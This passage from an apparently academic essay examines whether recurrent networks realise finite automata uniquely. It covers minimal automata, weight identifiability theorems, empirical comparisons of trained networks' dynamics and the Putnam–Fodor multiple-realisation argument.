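### Does the map work on new inputs?

One can also require a map to work on inputs that were not used to find it. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps worked on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy was low when the training and test sentences shared no names. This suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names rather than finding a general variable for the names' order.

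Generalisation is central to Geiger and colleagues' view. If the aim is only to explain one precisely defined behaviour, they are inclined to accept any abstraction under an invertible redescription as an implementation. They even suggest that Sutter and colleagues' theorem can be read positively, as a recipe for controlling a network in the algorithm's terms. But researchers usually want to predict what a network will do in new situations, and a contrived map is unlikely to help. Geiger and colleagues think this may be a reason to prefer linear maps. They cite a study by Jing Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

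The obvious test for a recurrent network is to find the map using short strings and keep it fixed for longer ones. A list of labels for the strings in van Rossem and Saxe's tree would fail, but the condition o = a in the hand-built network would pass. This test is fairer than requiring a linear map, because a nonlinear state that generalised would also pass. As with extraction, the test should measure fidelity to the network, not accuracy on the task.

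However, we cannot use generalisation to choose between explanations that all generalise. The two-state and three-state parity machines both give correct answers for inputs of every length. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so there are few other inputs on which to test its rival interpretations.

### Can several explanations be accepted?

An explanation of a network may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it, which several explanations could do equally well. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Philosophers who defend explanatory pluralism often have in mind explanations that serve different purposes or describe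 different levels. That kind of pluralism would not reconcile the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because the researchers held both the purpose and the method of simplification fixed.

Pluralism is easy to accept for the hand-built parity network because the two automata never conflict. A researcher can use the two-state machine to predict the network's outputs and the three-state machine to follow its hidden vectors.

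Pluralism is less satisfying for a one-unit input memory with a parity readout. Machines that count ones modulo 4 and modulo 6 both give the correct parity and have exact bridge maps from this network. The modulo-4 machine groups strings with two ones and six ones together, while the modulo-6 machine groups strings with no ones and six ones. The network keeps all these strings apart, and nothing in its update rule favours either grouping. A pluralist can accept that the network realises both machines, but neither explains much about it, because infinitely many others fit just as well. Pluralists still need something like a restriction on maps or a test of generalisation to decide which explanations are worth having.

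Interventions can sometimes show that seemingly rival accounts describe parts of the same explanation. The network described earlier runs two copies of the parity units and outputs the average of their differences. One account might locate the state in the first copy and another in the second. Swapping the difference from Even to Odd in only one copy changes the output from 0 to 0.5, which is not correct for either state. Swapping it in both copies gives 1, the correct output for Odd. So neither copy plays the role of the state alone, and the better explanation is that they realise it together.

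## Does behaviour determine a single automaton or a single network?

Every regular language has exactly one minimal deterministic automaton, apart from the names of its states. In 1993, Albertini and Sontag proved in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* that a recurrent network's exact response to its inputs almost always determines its weights. These two results don't rule out multiple realisation, because each holds only for a certain class of machines and "behaviour" means something different in each.

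### Why the minimal automaton is unique

Let M be any deterministic automaton that recognises the language and whose states can all be reached by some string. The proof compares M with the automaton whose states are the Myhill–Nerode classes of histories.

1. If two strings lead M to the same state, they have the same outputs after every continuation, so they belong to the same class. Each state of M therefore corresponds to exactly one class.
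2. Every class contains at least one string, and that string leads M to some state. No class is left without a state, so M has at least as many states as there are classes.
3. The automaton built from the classes has exactly one state per class. If M is minimal, it cannot have more, so its states and the classes pair off one to one.
4. The pairing preserves the machine's structure. The start state goes with the class of the empty string. If u leads to state q, then reading s leads to the state that goes with the class of us. The outputs match because both machines give the correct output after u.

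Any minimal automaton is therefore a relabelled copy of the class automaton, and any two minimal automata are relabelled copies of each other.

Only the third step requires finitely many classes, and M itself may have infinitely many states. Tiňo and colleagues use this to connect a network with a finite machine that it mimics exactly. They merge equivalent states among the hidden states that the network can reach. The result is identical to the original finite machine except for its state labels, provided that the original had no equivalent or unreachable states.

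### What minimisation discards

Uniqueness disappears without the word "minimal". A machine that counts ones modulo 4 computes parity, and so does one that counts them modulo 6, 8 or any other even number. The three-state machine from the hand-built parity network does too. It isn't a cruder or finer version of the modulo-4 machine, because the two machines group histories in conflicting ways:

| History | Hidden vector in the parity network | Number of ones modulo 4 | State of the minimal automaton |
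|---|---|---|---|
| empty | (0, 0) | 0 | Even |
| 11 | (1, 1) | 2 | Even |
| 110 | (0, 0) | 2 | Even |
| 1111 | (1, 1) | 0 | Even |

The three-state machine assigns the empty history and 110 to one state, and 11 and 1111 to another. The modulo-4 machine instead groups the empty history with 1111, and 11 with 110. The groupings differ because, when the number of 1s is even, the three-state machine separates histories by whether the latest symbol was a 1, while the modulo-4 machine separates them by the number of 1s modulo 4.

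Minimisation removes both distinctions. Van Rossem and Saxe minimised their automata with Hopcroft's algorithm, which refines a partition of the states efficiently. It starts by grouping the states by output, then splits a group whenever some symbol takes its members to different groups, and stops when no group needs splitting. For the modulo-4 machine, the starting groups are {0, 2} and {1, 3}. A 0 leaves every state where it is, and a 1 takes each group into the other, so neither group splits. The other machine's starting groups, {(0, 0), (1, 1)} and {(1, 0)}, don't split either, so both machines reduce to the two-state machine.

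Agreement between minimised automata is therefore weak evidence about mechanisms. If ten networks compute parity perfectly and extraction is faithful, their correct outputs guarantee that all ten yield the two-state machine, whether they count modulo 4, store the latest symbol as well as the parity, or do something else. Van Rossem and Saxe make a similar point about neuroscience, where they expect that different animals may learn different but equivalent versions of an algorithm. Comparing minimised automata could not detect such a difference.

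Michalenko and colleagues compared networks with the minimal automaton because infinitely many automata accept the same language, and they needed a standard one. The choice is sensible because a network that exactly follows any correct automaton also has a bridge map to the minimal one. But a perfect decoder for Even and Odd would not show which larger automaton, if any, the network follows.

Merrill and Tsilivis required merged states to have similar hidden vectors because they wanted the automaton to reflect the structure of the network's state space. The final minimisation drops that requirement and merges states with the same future outputs, however far apart their vectors are. Researchers who want to describe the mechanism should therefore keep the automaton from before this step and a record of which states were merged.

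If a network has finitely many reachable hidden vectors, its weights also determine a largest automaton, with one state for each vector. Ignoring unreachable states, every automaton the network realises comes from merging states of this one, and none is smaller than the minimal automaton. The hand-built network therefore realises only the three-state and two-state machines, so its weights rule out the modulo-4 machine even though that machine is consistent with its behaviour.

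### Nondeterministic automata

In a nondeterministic automaton, a state may have several transitions for the same symbol, and the automaton accepts a string if at least one path ends in an accepting state. This can greatly reduce the number of states needed. To accept the binary strings whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, a deterministic automaton needs 1,024 states, one for each combination of the last ten symbols. A nondeterministic one needs only eleven, because it can start a separate path at each 1 and accept if the string ends exactly nine symbols later on one of those paths.

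The price is that the smallest machine may not be unique. Suppose the only symbol is 1 and the language contains every string except the empty one. One state is not enough, because the start state must reject and some other state must accept. Two different automata manage with two states, P (the start) and Q (accepting):

- In one, a 1 leads from P to Q, and every further 1 leaves the automaton in Q.
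- In the other, a 1 may leave the automaton in P or take it to Q, and Q has no transitions. An accepting path waits in P and moves to Q on the last symbol.

Renaming the states cannot turn one automaton into the other, because the loop is on the accepting state in one and on the start state in the other. The uniqueness proof fails at its first step because a string no longer leads to a single state.

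Although a recurrent network is deterministic, extracting an automaton from it can produce a nondeterministic one if the method merges states that have different successors, as Merrill and Tsilivis's method can. Making the automaton deterministic and then minimising it gives a unique automaton. But if researchers report the nondeterministic version because it is smaller, another automaton of the same size may describe the outputs equally well.

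### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton is unique in a looser sense. Let v be its state vector, Mₓ the matrix that multiplies v when the automaton reads the symbol x, and c·v its output. Any invertible matrix T gives new coordinates w = Tv for the same machine. The symbol matrices become TMₓT⁻¹, the output weights become cT⁻¹, and every output stays the same because T and T⁻¹ cancel.

Two minimal weighted automata with the same behaviour differ only by an invertible change of basis T. This follows from the Hankel matrix, the table of outputs for every prefix and suffix. An automaton with n states factors this matrix into one matrix for prefixes and one for suffixes. When n equals the rank of the Hankel matrix, any two such factorisations differ by an invertible matrix, which is T. Albertini and Sontag recall the equivalent fact from control theory, that the behaviour of a linear system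 generically determines it only up to an invertible change of variables.

In one minimal version for parity, the two components of v stand for Even and Odd. They start at (1, 0), and reading a 1 swaps them. Taking their sum and difference as new components gives another minimal version, in which neither component stands for Even or Odd. This version starts at (1, 1). The first component never changes, and reading a 1 reverses the sign of the second. Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives the output.

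So if a spectral method extracts a weighted automaton with two states, we cannot treat "state 2" as a state of the network. The behaviour determines only the properties that stay the same under every change of basis. These include the number of states and the eigenvalues of each symbol's matrix, which for the symbol 1 are 1 and −1 in both versions of the parity machine.

### Predicting a random sequence and generating one

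A probabilistic automaton is a weighted automaton whose weights are probabilities. Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that such automata are equivalent to hidden Markov models and that one can convert between the two efficiently. Requiring probabilities rules out many changes of basis, including the one that gives the sum-and-difference version of parity, which contains a negative number, but it does not make the smallest model unique.

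Consider a generator with two states, A and B, that starts in A:

- In A, it always emits a 0. It moves to B with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays.
- In B, it moves to A with probability 1/4 and emits a 1. Otherwise it stays and emits a 0.

Exchanging the two probabilities gives a second generator, which leaves A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 1/2. In both generators, the gap between successive 1s is the time spent in A plus the time spent in B. This total has the same distribution whichever wait comes first, so the two generators produce sequences with exactly the same statistics. No smaller generator can produce these sequences, because a single state would emit each symbol independently of the last, and here a 1 never directly follows another 1.

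Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield grouped histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and called the groups causal states. The grouping follows the Myhill–Nerode relation, with probabilities in place of definite outputs. They proved that the causal states form the smallest machine that predicts as well as the whole history, and that it is the only one of that size, up to relabelling of its states.

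The smallest predictor may be much larger than the smallest generator. In the example, a predictor has to count the 0s since the last 1. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0 straight after a 1, 1/8 after one 0, and 5/28 after two, and it keeps rising towards 1/4 without reaching it. Each number of 0s is therefore a separate causal state, so the predictor needs infinitely many states, although two are enough to generate the sequence.

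A network trained to imitate a hidden Markov model, with random numbers as input, could work like either generator, and researchers could not tell which from its output statistics. Before looking inside the network for the states of the model that produced the training data, they should check whether another model of the same size produces the same statistics.

### When inputs and outputs fix the weights

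All the machines so far leave open how a network implements its states. Albertini and Sontag's theorem goes further and recovers the network itself. Their 1993 article treats networks that change continuously in time. Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, prove a version for networks that move in steps. Without an optional term that carries part of each unit's previous value forward, these have the form

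hₜ = σ(Vhₜ₋₁ + Wxₜ)

yₜ = Chₜ

The theorem has the following assumptions:

- **Activation function.** Both networks use the same smooth function σ, which is odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z). Its slope is not zero at z = 0 and approaches zero for large inputs, and infinitely many of its higher derivatives at 0 are nonzero. The function tanh qualifies.
- **Start and biases.** The hidden state starts at zero, and the units have no biases.
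- **Input weights.** Every unit receives some input directly. No two units have the same input weights, or the same weights with opposite signs.
- **Readout.** The output is a weighted sum with no rounding, and every unit contributes directly to at least one output.
- **Controllability.** The columns of W, VW, V²W and so on together span all the dimensions of the hidden space.
- **Behaviour.** The two networks give exactly the same outputs for every sequence of real-valued input vectors.

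The conditions on the weights are generic. They fail only where certain polynomials in the weights equal zero, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy them with probability 1.

Under these assumptions, the two networks have the same number of units, and there is a matrix T such that

V′ = T⁻¹VT, W′ = T⁻¹W, C′ = CT

These are the equations for a change of basis, but T can now only reorder the units and flip the signs of some of them. Because σ is odd, flipping a unit's sign makes no difference if the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights are also flipped. With n units, there are 2ⁿn! such matrices, or about 10¹⁸⁸ for 100 units, but the networks they produce are all essentially the same.

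A single unit with no recurrent connection shows why a nonlinear function leaves so little freedom. Suppose two such units have input weights b and b′ and output weights c and c′, and respond identically to every real input x:

cσ(bx) = c′σ(b′x)

Equating the first derivatives at x = 0 gives cb = c′b′. If σ were linear, this would be the only constraint, and one could double b and halve c without changing the output. But the third derivative of tanh at 0 is not zero, so cb³ = c′b′³ as well. If cb is not zero, dividing the second equation by the first gives b² = b′², so the weights are the same up to a sign.

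With many units, the first output after the start is a weighted sum of curves σ(w·x), one for each unit. Albertini and Sontag show that these curves are linearly independent if no two units have the same input weights up to sign. Each unit in one network must then match a unit in the other in its input and output weights. Longer input sequences determine the recurrent weights.

### Extensions and exceptions

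The continuous-time theorem also covers suitable functions that are not odd, and in that case networks with the same behaviour can differ only in the order of their units. The activation function need not be known in advance, because the responses essentially determine it. For suitable activation functions, Albertini and Sontag also show that a single well-chosen input signal can distinguish any two networks that are not equivalent, and that in theory almost any random signal would do. They give no algorithm for recovering the weights and leave the effect of noise as an open problem.

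Fefferman and Markel (1993) prove a similar result for networks without recurrence in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. Apart from technicalities, a feedforward tanh network's outputs across all inputs determine its architecture, weights and thresholds, however many layers it has.

Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, allow any starting vector and replace the conditions on readout and controllability with observability. A network is observable if any two different hidden states give different outputs for some input sequence, or, in automata terms, if it has no equivalent states. Observability is also necessary for uniqueness. If two hidden states were equivalent, the network would behave the same when started in either, but no reordering or sign change that preserves the input weights would turn one start into the other.

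The hand-built parity network fails this test because (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equivalent. It also has two units with identical input weights, and its thresholds are not smooth, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks either, and its conclusion is false for them. Multiplying a ReLU unit's bias and all its input weights by any positive factor, and dividing all its output weights by the same factor, leaves every output of the network unchanged.

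### Why trained networks can still differ

Two tanh networks that solve the same task rarely have the same behaviour in Albertini and Sontag's sense, so the theorem does not generally rule out different networks for the same task. The networks agree only on rounded answers to strings of discrete symbols, and both the rounding and the discrete symbols remove constraints that the proof needs.

The earlier single unit, with b = 1 and c = 2, gives the same outputs at −1, 0 and 1 as a unit with b = 2 and a suitable c, which is approximately 1.58. If those three numbers encode the only symbols, no string can distinguish the two units. Their outputs do differ at 0.5, where they are 0.92 and 1.20, but 0.5 doesn't encode a symbol. If only the sign of the output counts as the answer, all units with positive b and c give the same answers, even if the input can be any real number.

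The robustness to noise that Casey's theorem assumes guarantees that a network's weights are not unique. Suppose a tanh network gives the correct rounded answer on every string, even if noise moves each activation by up to 0.1 at every step. Changing its recurrent and input weights slightly has the same effect as adding a little noise. With 100 units and one active input of size 1, changing each of these weights by at most 0.0009 changes the sum that a unit receives by at most 101 × 0.0009, or about 0.09. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so the activation moves by no more than that. The original network could therefore have taken each of the altered network's steps under the permitted noise, so the altered network's answers remain correct on strings of every length.

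A robust network is thus surrounded by a continuous range of weight settings that give the same answers. By Albertini and Sontag's theorem, any two networks in this range that meet the theorem's conditions must differ in their exact responses to some real-valued inputs, unless one is a reordered or sign-flipped copy of the other. The task never tests those differences. This argument shows only that small differences are possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether training also produces large ones.

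Some networks that differ in structure but give the same responses also fall outside the generic conditions. Splitting a unit into two copies with the same input weights, and dividing its outgoing weights between them, gives a larger network with exactly the same responses. The theorem excludes this network because two of its units have identical input weights. Trained networks may contain units that are almost copies, and since the theorem assumes exact equality, it does not guarantee that networks with nearly equal responses have nearly equal weights.

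Even where the theorem applies, it would not determine which automaton explains a network. Researchers usually have a network's weights, but one set of weights may support several bridge maps. Lewis's uniqueness clause concerns how many things within a network play a state's role, not how many networks share the same behaviour.

The table brings together what each kind of behaviour determines:

| What is held fixed | What one looks for | Is it unique? | Up to which transformation |
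|---|---|---|---|
| Output after every string | Minimal deterministic automaton | Yes | Renaming states |
| Output after every string | Deterministic automaton of any size | No | |
| Acceptance or rejection of every string | Minimal nondeterministic automaton | Not always | |
| Exact numerical output after every string | Minimal weighted automaton | Yes | Invertible change of basis |
| Probabilities of all futures, given each history | Minimal predictive machine | Yes | Renaming states |
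| Probabilities of all sequences | Smallest generating model | Not always | |
| Exact output for every real-valued input sequence | Weights of a network that meets Albertini and Sontag's conditions | Yes | Reordering units and, if the activation function is odd, flipping signs |
| Rounded answers to strings of discrete symbols | Weights of a robust tanh network | No | |

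## How much do networks trained on the same task differ inside?

A robust network keeps giving the same answers if its weights change slightly, but separately trained networks may still work in different ways. To find out whether they do, researchers have trained hundreds or thousands of networks on one task and compared their weights, the geometry of their hidden states, the arrangement of their fixed points and cycles, and the machines extracted from them. Two networks may match at one of these levels and differ at another.

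### Weights

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 simple recurrent networks on four tasks:

- **Flip-flop:** remember the last nonzero input on each of several channels.
- **Delayed discrimination:** report which of two pulses, separated by a delay, was larger.
- **Sine waves:** produce a wave whose frequency is set by a constant input.
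- **Path integration:** keep track of a position from speed and direction.

They stopped training each network soon after its error fell below a threshold for the task, so all the networks performed about equally well.

Reordering a network's units doesn't change what it does. Huang and colleagues therefore defined the distance between two recurrent weight matrices as

d(V₁, V₂) = min ‖V₁ − PᵀV₂P‖

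where the minimum is over all reorderings P of the units, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This measure makes no allowance for sign flips, so two networks that are the same by Albertini and Sontag's theorem can be far apart.

Making the task harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output increased the distance between the networks' weights. Huang and colleagues think this is partly because of feature learning. A network can sometimes solve an easy task with the features that its random starting weights already provide, but a harder task requires larger weight changes. Networks that move further from their starting points end up further from each other. The distance also increased when Huang and colleagues strengthened feature learning directly.

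Huang and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar weights, but some of this apparent convergence may come from how they corrected for size. They divided the distance between networks' weights by the number of weights. A network with n units has n² recurrent weights, so if a typical weight differs by the same amount at every width, the distance grows in proportion to n and the corrected distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

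### Geometry of hidden states

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. They used four architectures (simple networks, GRUs, LSTMs and another gated design), two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, with 30 random seeds for each combination.

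To compare the geometry of two networks, they gave both the same inputs and recorded the hidden states. They kept the directions in which each network's states varied most, then looked for the linear transformations that maximised the correlation between the two sets of recordings. By this measure, a rotated or stretched copy of a network's hidden states is identical to the original.

Even so, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function on all three tasks. When the task was to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other, trained ReLU networks had hidden states more like those of untrained ReLU networks than like those of trained tanh networks. Similar geometry may therefore reflect the choice of activation function more than anything the networks learned, so comparing geometry requires untrained networks as a control, just as extraction does.

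A bridge map can work even when networks differ greatly in geometry, because the regions it assigns to states may have different shapes and positions in each network.

### Fixed points and cycles

A fixed point is a hidden state that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the hidden state travels round repeatedly. When either is stable, nearby hidden states move towards it. Bending or stretching the hidden space changes the positions of fixed points and limit cycles, but not how many there are or which lead to which. Networks with different geometry can therefore have the same number of fixed points and limit cycles, connected in the same way.

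Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that networks trained on the same task usually had similar arrangements of fixed points. For a flip-flop task with three channels, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of remembered values. Saddle points between them directed the hidden state to the correct stable point after each input. The researchers turned this arrangement into a graph by starting the network 100 times near each fixed point and recording where it went. The graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions.

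This task is a finite-state computation. Once every channel has received a value, the minimal automaton has eight states, and each stable fixed point corresponds to one of them. The saddles help explain how the network moves between these states, but don't correspond to states themselves.

The other two tasks gave similar results with more exceptions. For each frequency, networks that generated sine waves had one fixed point in the middle of the loop. Networks that added up inputs stored the total along a line of approximate fixed points. The simple networks added along a single direction in hidden space, while the gated ones used many. The arrangement of points along the line also varied with the activation function.

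The graphs could be compared only if they had the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks with an unusual number. These made up fewer than 10 per cent of the networks, but were the most likely to have worked differently.

### Different dynamics for the same task

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found much more variety. Their simplest network has two units and follows the equation

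dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x)

It starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) at time 10. Only the four weights in W can change. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 of these networks from random starting weights and described three kinds of solution:

- The network settles at a stable fixed point near the target.
- It joins a limit cycle that passes near the target.
- It passes through the target and then gradually decays to zero.

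All three are in the right place at time 10 and diverge afterwards. Turner and colleagues found that the kind of solution a network reached depended on its initial weights. Some solutions formed isolated islands in the space of weights. Others lay on a continuous surface, with boundaries where the dynamics changed from one kind to another. Two networks on either side of such a boundary can have nearly the same weights but different mechanisms.

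Larger networks varied too. Turner and colleagues trained 400 simple networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks. In one task, a version of delayed discrimination, some networks stored the size of the first pulse during the delay at a slow point, where the hidden state barely moves. Others stored it in a limit cycle, with a different cycle for each size. Both kinds of network performed well on the training range, even though the second pulse could arrive at any point in the cycle.

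Turner and colleagues suggest that their results disagree with those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues partly because the tasks differed. A flip-flop network must give an informative output at every step, whereas Turner and colleagues' networks had to do so only at the end of a trial. This conjecture is plausible because a network's activity can take more forms during the delay if it doesn't have to output anything then. Turner and colleagues also tested a task that required adding up one of two inputs, and found that networks differed in degree but not in kind.

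When ordinary training always produces the same arrangement, the reason may be that gradient descent finds it easily, not that the task requires it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalises each new network if its activity can be predicted linearly from that of earlier ones. The resulting networks kept information in continually changing patterns of activity, without fixed points. Some performed better than ordinary networks on difficult inputs outside the training distribution.

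### What makes networks more alike?

Huang and colleagues measured differences in dynamics by expanding each network's recorded activity into more dimensions, then fitting a linear rule that predicts the next step from the current one. The distance between two networks is the distance between their rules after the rotation or reflection that best aligns them. They also measured how much the networks' errors varied when a trial, or the delay within it, was twice as long as in training.

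| What increases | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Variation in errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Fall | Rise | Falls |
| Feature learning | Fall | Rise | Rises |
| Network width | Fall | Fall | Falls |
| Penalty for dense or high-rank weights | Fall | Fall | Falls |

The first row supports a principle proposed by Cao and Yamins, that harder tasks allow fewer solutions. It also shows why weights are a poor guide to mechanism, since the networks' dynamics became more alike as their weights diverged.

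Extra width makes the dynamics less varied when the strength of feature learning is kept constant. In an ordinary network, extra width tends to weaken feature learning, which can make the dynamics more varied.

These are averages over pairs of networks, so they can fall even if the networks still divide into two kinds. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several qualitatively different solutions to future work, though delayed discrimination, one of their four tasks, may already be an example. Their separate measure of geometry did not follow the same pattern as the dynamics.

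### Extracted machines and unfamiliar inputs

The variation in errors cannot distinguish two networks that fail equally badly in different ways. Turner and colleagues looked at the outputs themselves. In their interval reproduction task, a network receives a Ready pulse and then, 20 to 50 steps later, a Set pulse. It must then wait for the same interval before producing a Go pulse.

One network starts counting down from 50 when it receives the Ready pulse. The Set pulse moves its hidden state back to an earlier point on its path, and the network produces the Go pulse when the path ends. If the Set pulse is very late, the network produces a Go pulse first. Another network uses separate regions of hidden space before and after the Set pulse. Its path before the Set pulse is nearly circular, and if the pulse doesn't come, the hidden state apparently goes round a limit cycle. Ordinary trials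 end too soon to reveal either behaviour.

Turner and colleagues then reduced each network to a small graph. They ran the network for long periods with and without inputs, and merged regions of hidden space that had the same output and the same past and future under every input. The graph is a kind of extracted machine. The 400 networks gave only a few different graphs, and the four most common covered 93 per cent of the networks.

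Architecture affected which machines appeared. The most common machine among GRUs never occurred among the 400 simple networks, although other machines appeared in every architecture. Activity during ordinary trials predicted a network's machine with a score of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two most common machines were especially hard to tell apart because they differed only in what happened after the Go pulse.

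This variety is consistent with the uniqueness of the minimal automaton, because the networks behave differently on some inputs and so have different minimal automata. Extracting automata only from ordinary trials would miss the difference.

### States as fixed points or as phases

A network can also store the states of an automaton as phases of an oscillation. In *Recurrent networks recognize patterns with low-dimensional oscillations*, Murray (2023) trained a network of 100 tanh units on a task based on the card game SET. The network receives three colours in turn, each green, purple or red, and must accept the sequence if the colours are all the same or all different.

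A three-state automaton can check whether the colours are all the same or all different by counting modulo 3. Green adds 0, purple adds 1 and red subtracts 1. The total is a multiple of 3 in exactly those two cases.

The network's hidden state went round a limit cycle, making two full turns in a trial without colours. Purple moved it forward by about 120 degrees, red moved it back by about 120 degrees, and green had little effect. At the end of a trial, it was in one of three places on the cycle, one for accepted sequences and two for rejected ones. Murray had expected the network to store its progress as stable fixed points, with each colour moving the hidden state from one to another.

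Murray checked this account by predicting where rejected sequences would end. Purple, green, purple adds 240 degrees, which should leave the network 120 degrees behind the accepting phase. Red, green, red should leave it 120 degrees ahead. Both predictions were correct. Murray also wrote down a simple oscillator,

f(t) = 7 sin(2πt/0.29 + Φ) − 1.5

where t is in seconds and Φ is the total of the shifts so far. It roughly reproduced the main oscillation in the network's activity.

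No fixed map from positions on the cycle to the three states satisfies the transition equation. When no colour is shown, the automaton should stay in its state, but the hidden state travels all the way round the cycle and passes through the positions that represent the other two. One solution is for the bridge map to take time as an additional argument, so that it can compare the current phase with that of an undisturbed oscillation. Another is to treat the positions on the cycle as states of a larger automaton that advances at every step. A network with three stable fixed points would need neither the time argument nor the larger automaton.

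The two realisations agree on the three-state machine, if one reads the phase at the right time, but differ in their fixed points and cycles. Changing the trial length should distinguish them. By Murray's formula, a third of a turn takes about 97 milliseconds. If the trial ran that much longer, an accepted sequence would move to a rejecting phase, while a network at a stable fixed point would keep the right answer. This remains a prediction because Murray used only 500-millisecond trials.

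*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that networks trained on a modular arithmetic task without any bias towards oscillation sometimes learned phase codes and sometimes solved it with qualitatively different dynamics.

### A stored count or a recomputed one

Networks with different architectures can differ even more. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs, LSTMs and small transformers to reproduce a quantity. The network receives 1 to 20 demonstration symbols followed by a trigger, and must then produce the same number of response symbols and an end symbol.

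One algorithm for this keeps a single count, which goes up with each demonstration symbol and down with each response. Another counts the two kinds of symbol separately and stops when the counts are equal. A third stores no count and instead computes a sum over the whole sequence at every step, with each demonstration symbol as +1 and each response as −1.

Grant and colleagues tested these algorithms with interchange interventions, using rotations of the activations to locate each variable. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the network then behaved as the algorithm predicted. (In these sequences, the demonstration symbols came in three varieties.)

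| Network | Single count | Two separate counts | Value of each symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 95 | 48 and 42 | |
| LSTM | 99 | 54 and 54 | |
| Transformer without position information | 11 | | 88 |
| Transformer with position information | 13 | | 80 |

The recurrent networks mostly followed the first algorithm and the transformers the third. In another test, Grant and colleagues replaced the latest hidden vector after a transformer's first layer with one from a different sequence. In 96 per cent of trials, this did not change the transformer's behaviour. The same swap would change a recurrent network's behaviour, because its hidden state is its only record of the past.

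The transformers' architecture explains the difference. A transformer passes information between positions in the sequence only through its attention layers. To update a running count at every symbol, it would need a separate layer for each update, and these transformers had only one or two.

The recurrent networks also differed from one another. When the same symbol served for both demonstration and response, the single count scored 96 per cent in LSTMs but only 37 per cent in GRUs. Allowing any invertible linear map, not just rotations, raised the GRUs' score to 99 per cent. But it also raised the scores for the two separate counts to 97 and 98 per cent, so the result does not show which algorithm the GRUs followed.

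A minimal automaton could not settle that question either. With up to 20 objects, two separate counts can form 210 combinations before the response is complete, but the rest of the sequence depends only on the difference between them. Minimisation merges the 210 combinations into 20 states, one for each value of the single count.

The recurrent networks and the transformers give the same outputs, and so agree on the minimal automaton, for the quantities on which both are accurate. Below that level they have little in common, since a transformer has no recurrent update rule with fixed points or cycles to compare with those of a recurrent network. Grant and colleagues held out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 during training, but all four lie within the training range, so correct answers on them are consistent with both solutions.

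Larger quantities might separate the two. Attention takes a weighted average. If it weights all symbols equally, then after R responses to D demonstration symbols the transformer has

(D − R)/(D + R)

to go on. This reaches zero at the right moment, but one response earlier it is only 1/(2D − 1), or about 0.026 for 20 objects and 0.005 for 100. The transformer would need ever finer distinctions to stop in the right place. An LSTM has the best chance of counting correctly far beyond 20, since GRUs cannot count without limit either. Even its count may not be exact, though. In the GRUs that Grant and colleagues examined most closely, interventions on the count already became less accurate as the numbers grew, well within the range of training.

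## Does multiple realisation block the reduction?

Murray's network kept a running total as the phase of an oscillation, while flip-flop networks store values at stable fixed points. If networks can perform finite-state tasks in such different ways, they may share no internal feature that we could identify with the states of an automaton. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued from this kind of variety that psychology cannot be reduced to any lower-level science.

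### The antireductionist argument

Some reductions match terms one to one. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of the cook's rule that baking soda bubbles when you mix it with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, the sour taste with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and the rule then follows from chemistry.

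In 1967 Putnam argued that pain is unlikely to work like this. If pain were a brain state, the same physical-chemical state would have to occur in every creature that feels pain, whether mammal, reptile or mollusc, and in no creature that doesn't. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* quotes, Putnam allows that such a state may exist but calls this an "ambitious hypothesis". Fodor (1974) extended the argument to all the sciences above physics, which he called the special sciences. It depends on the notion of a kind, a grouping that figures in a science's laws or explanations:

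1. Reducing a higher-level science requires bridge laws that identify each of its kinds with a single lower-level kind.
2. Many different lower-level kinds realise the same higher-level kind.
3. The disjunction of these lower-level kinds ("this, or that, or that") is not itself a kind, and no lower-level law mentions it.
4. Therefore no lower-level science can reduce the higher-level one.

Here the higher-level kind is the odd-parity state, and the law is that a system in Odd moves to Even when it reads a 1. In the hand-built network, being in Odd means o − a = 1. In the version that carries forward only the parity bit, it means one unit is on. In van Rossem and Saxe's trained network, it means having one of many hidden vectors, and in a network that worked like Murray's, it might mean an oscillation is half a turn late. Network theory has terms for activations, weights and fixed points,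 but none that covers all of these cases. If the argument is sound, network theory can't reduce the parity machine.

Fodor accepted that every particular event in the special sciences is a physical event. Likewise, whenever a network is in Odd, some hidden vector puts it there. His argument concerns types, so the question for the network is whether all occurrences of Odd belong to one type of hidden state.

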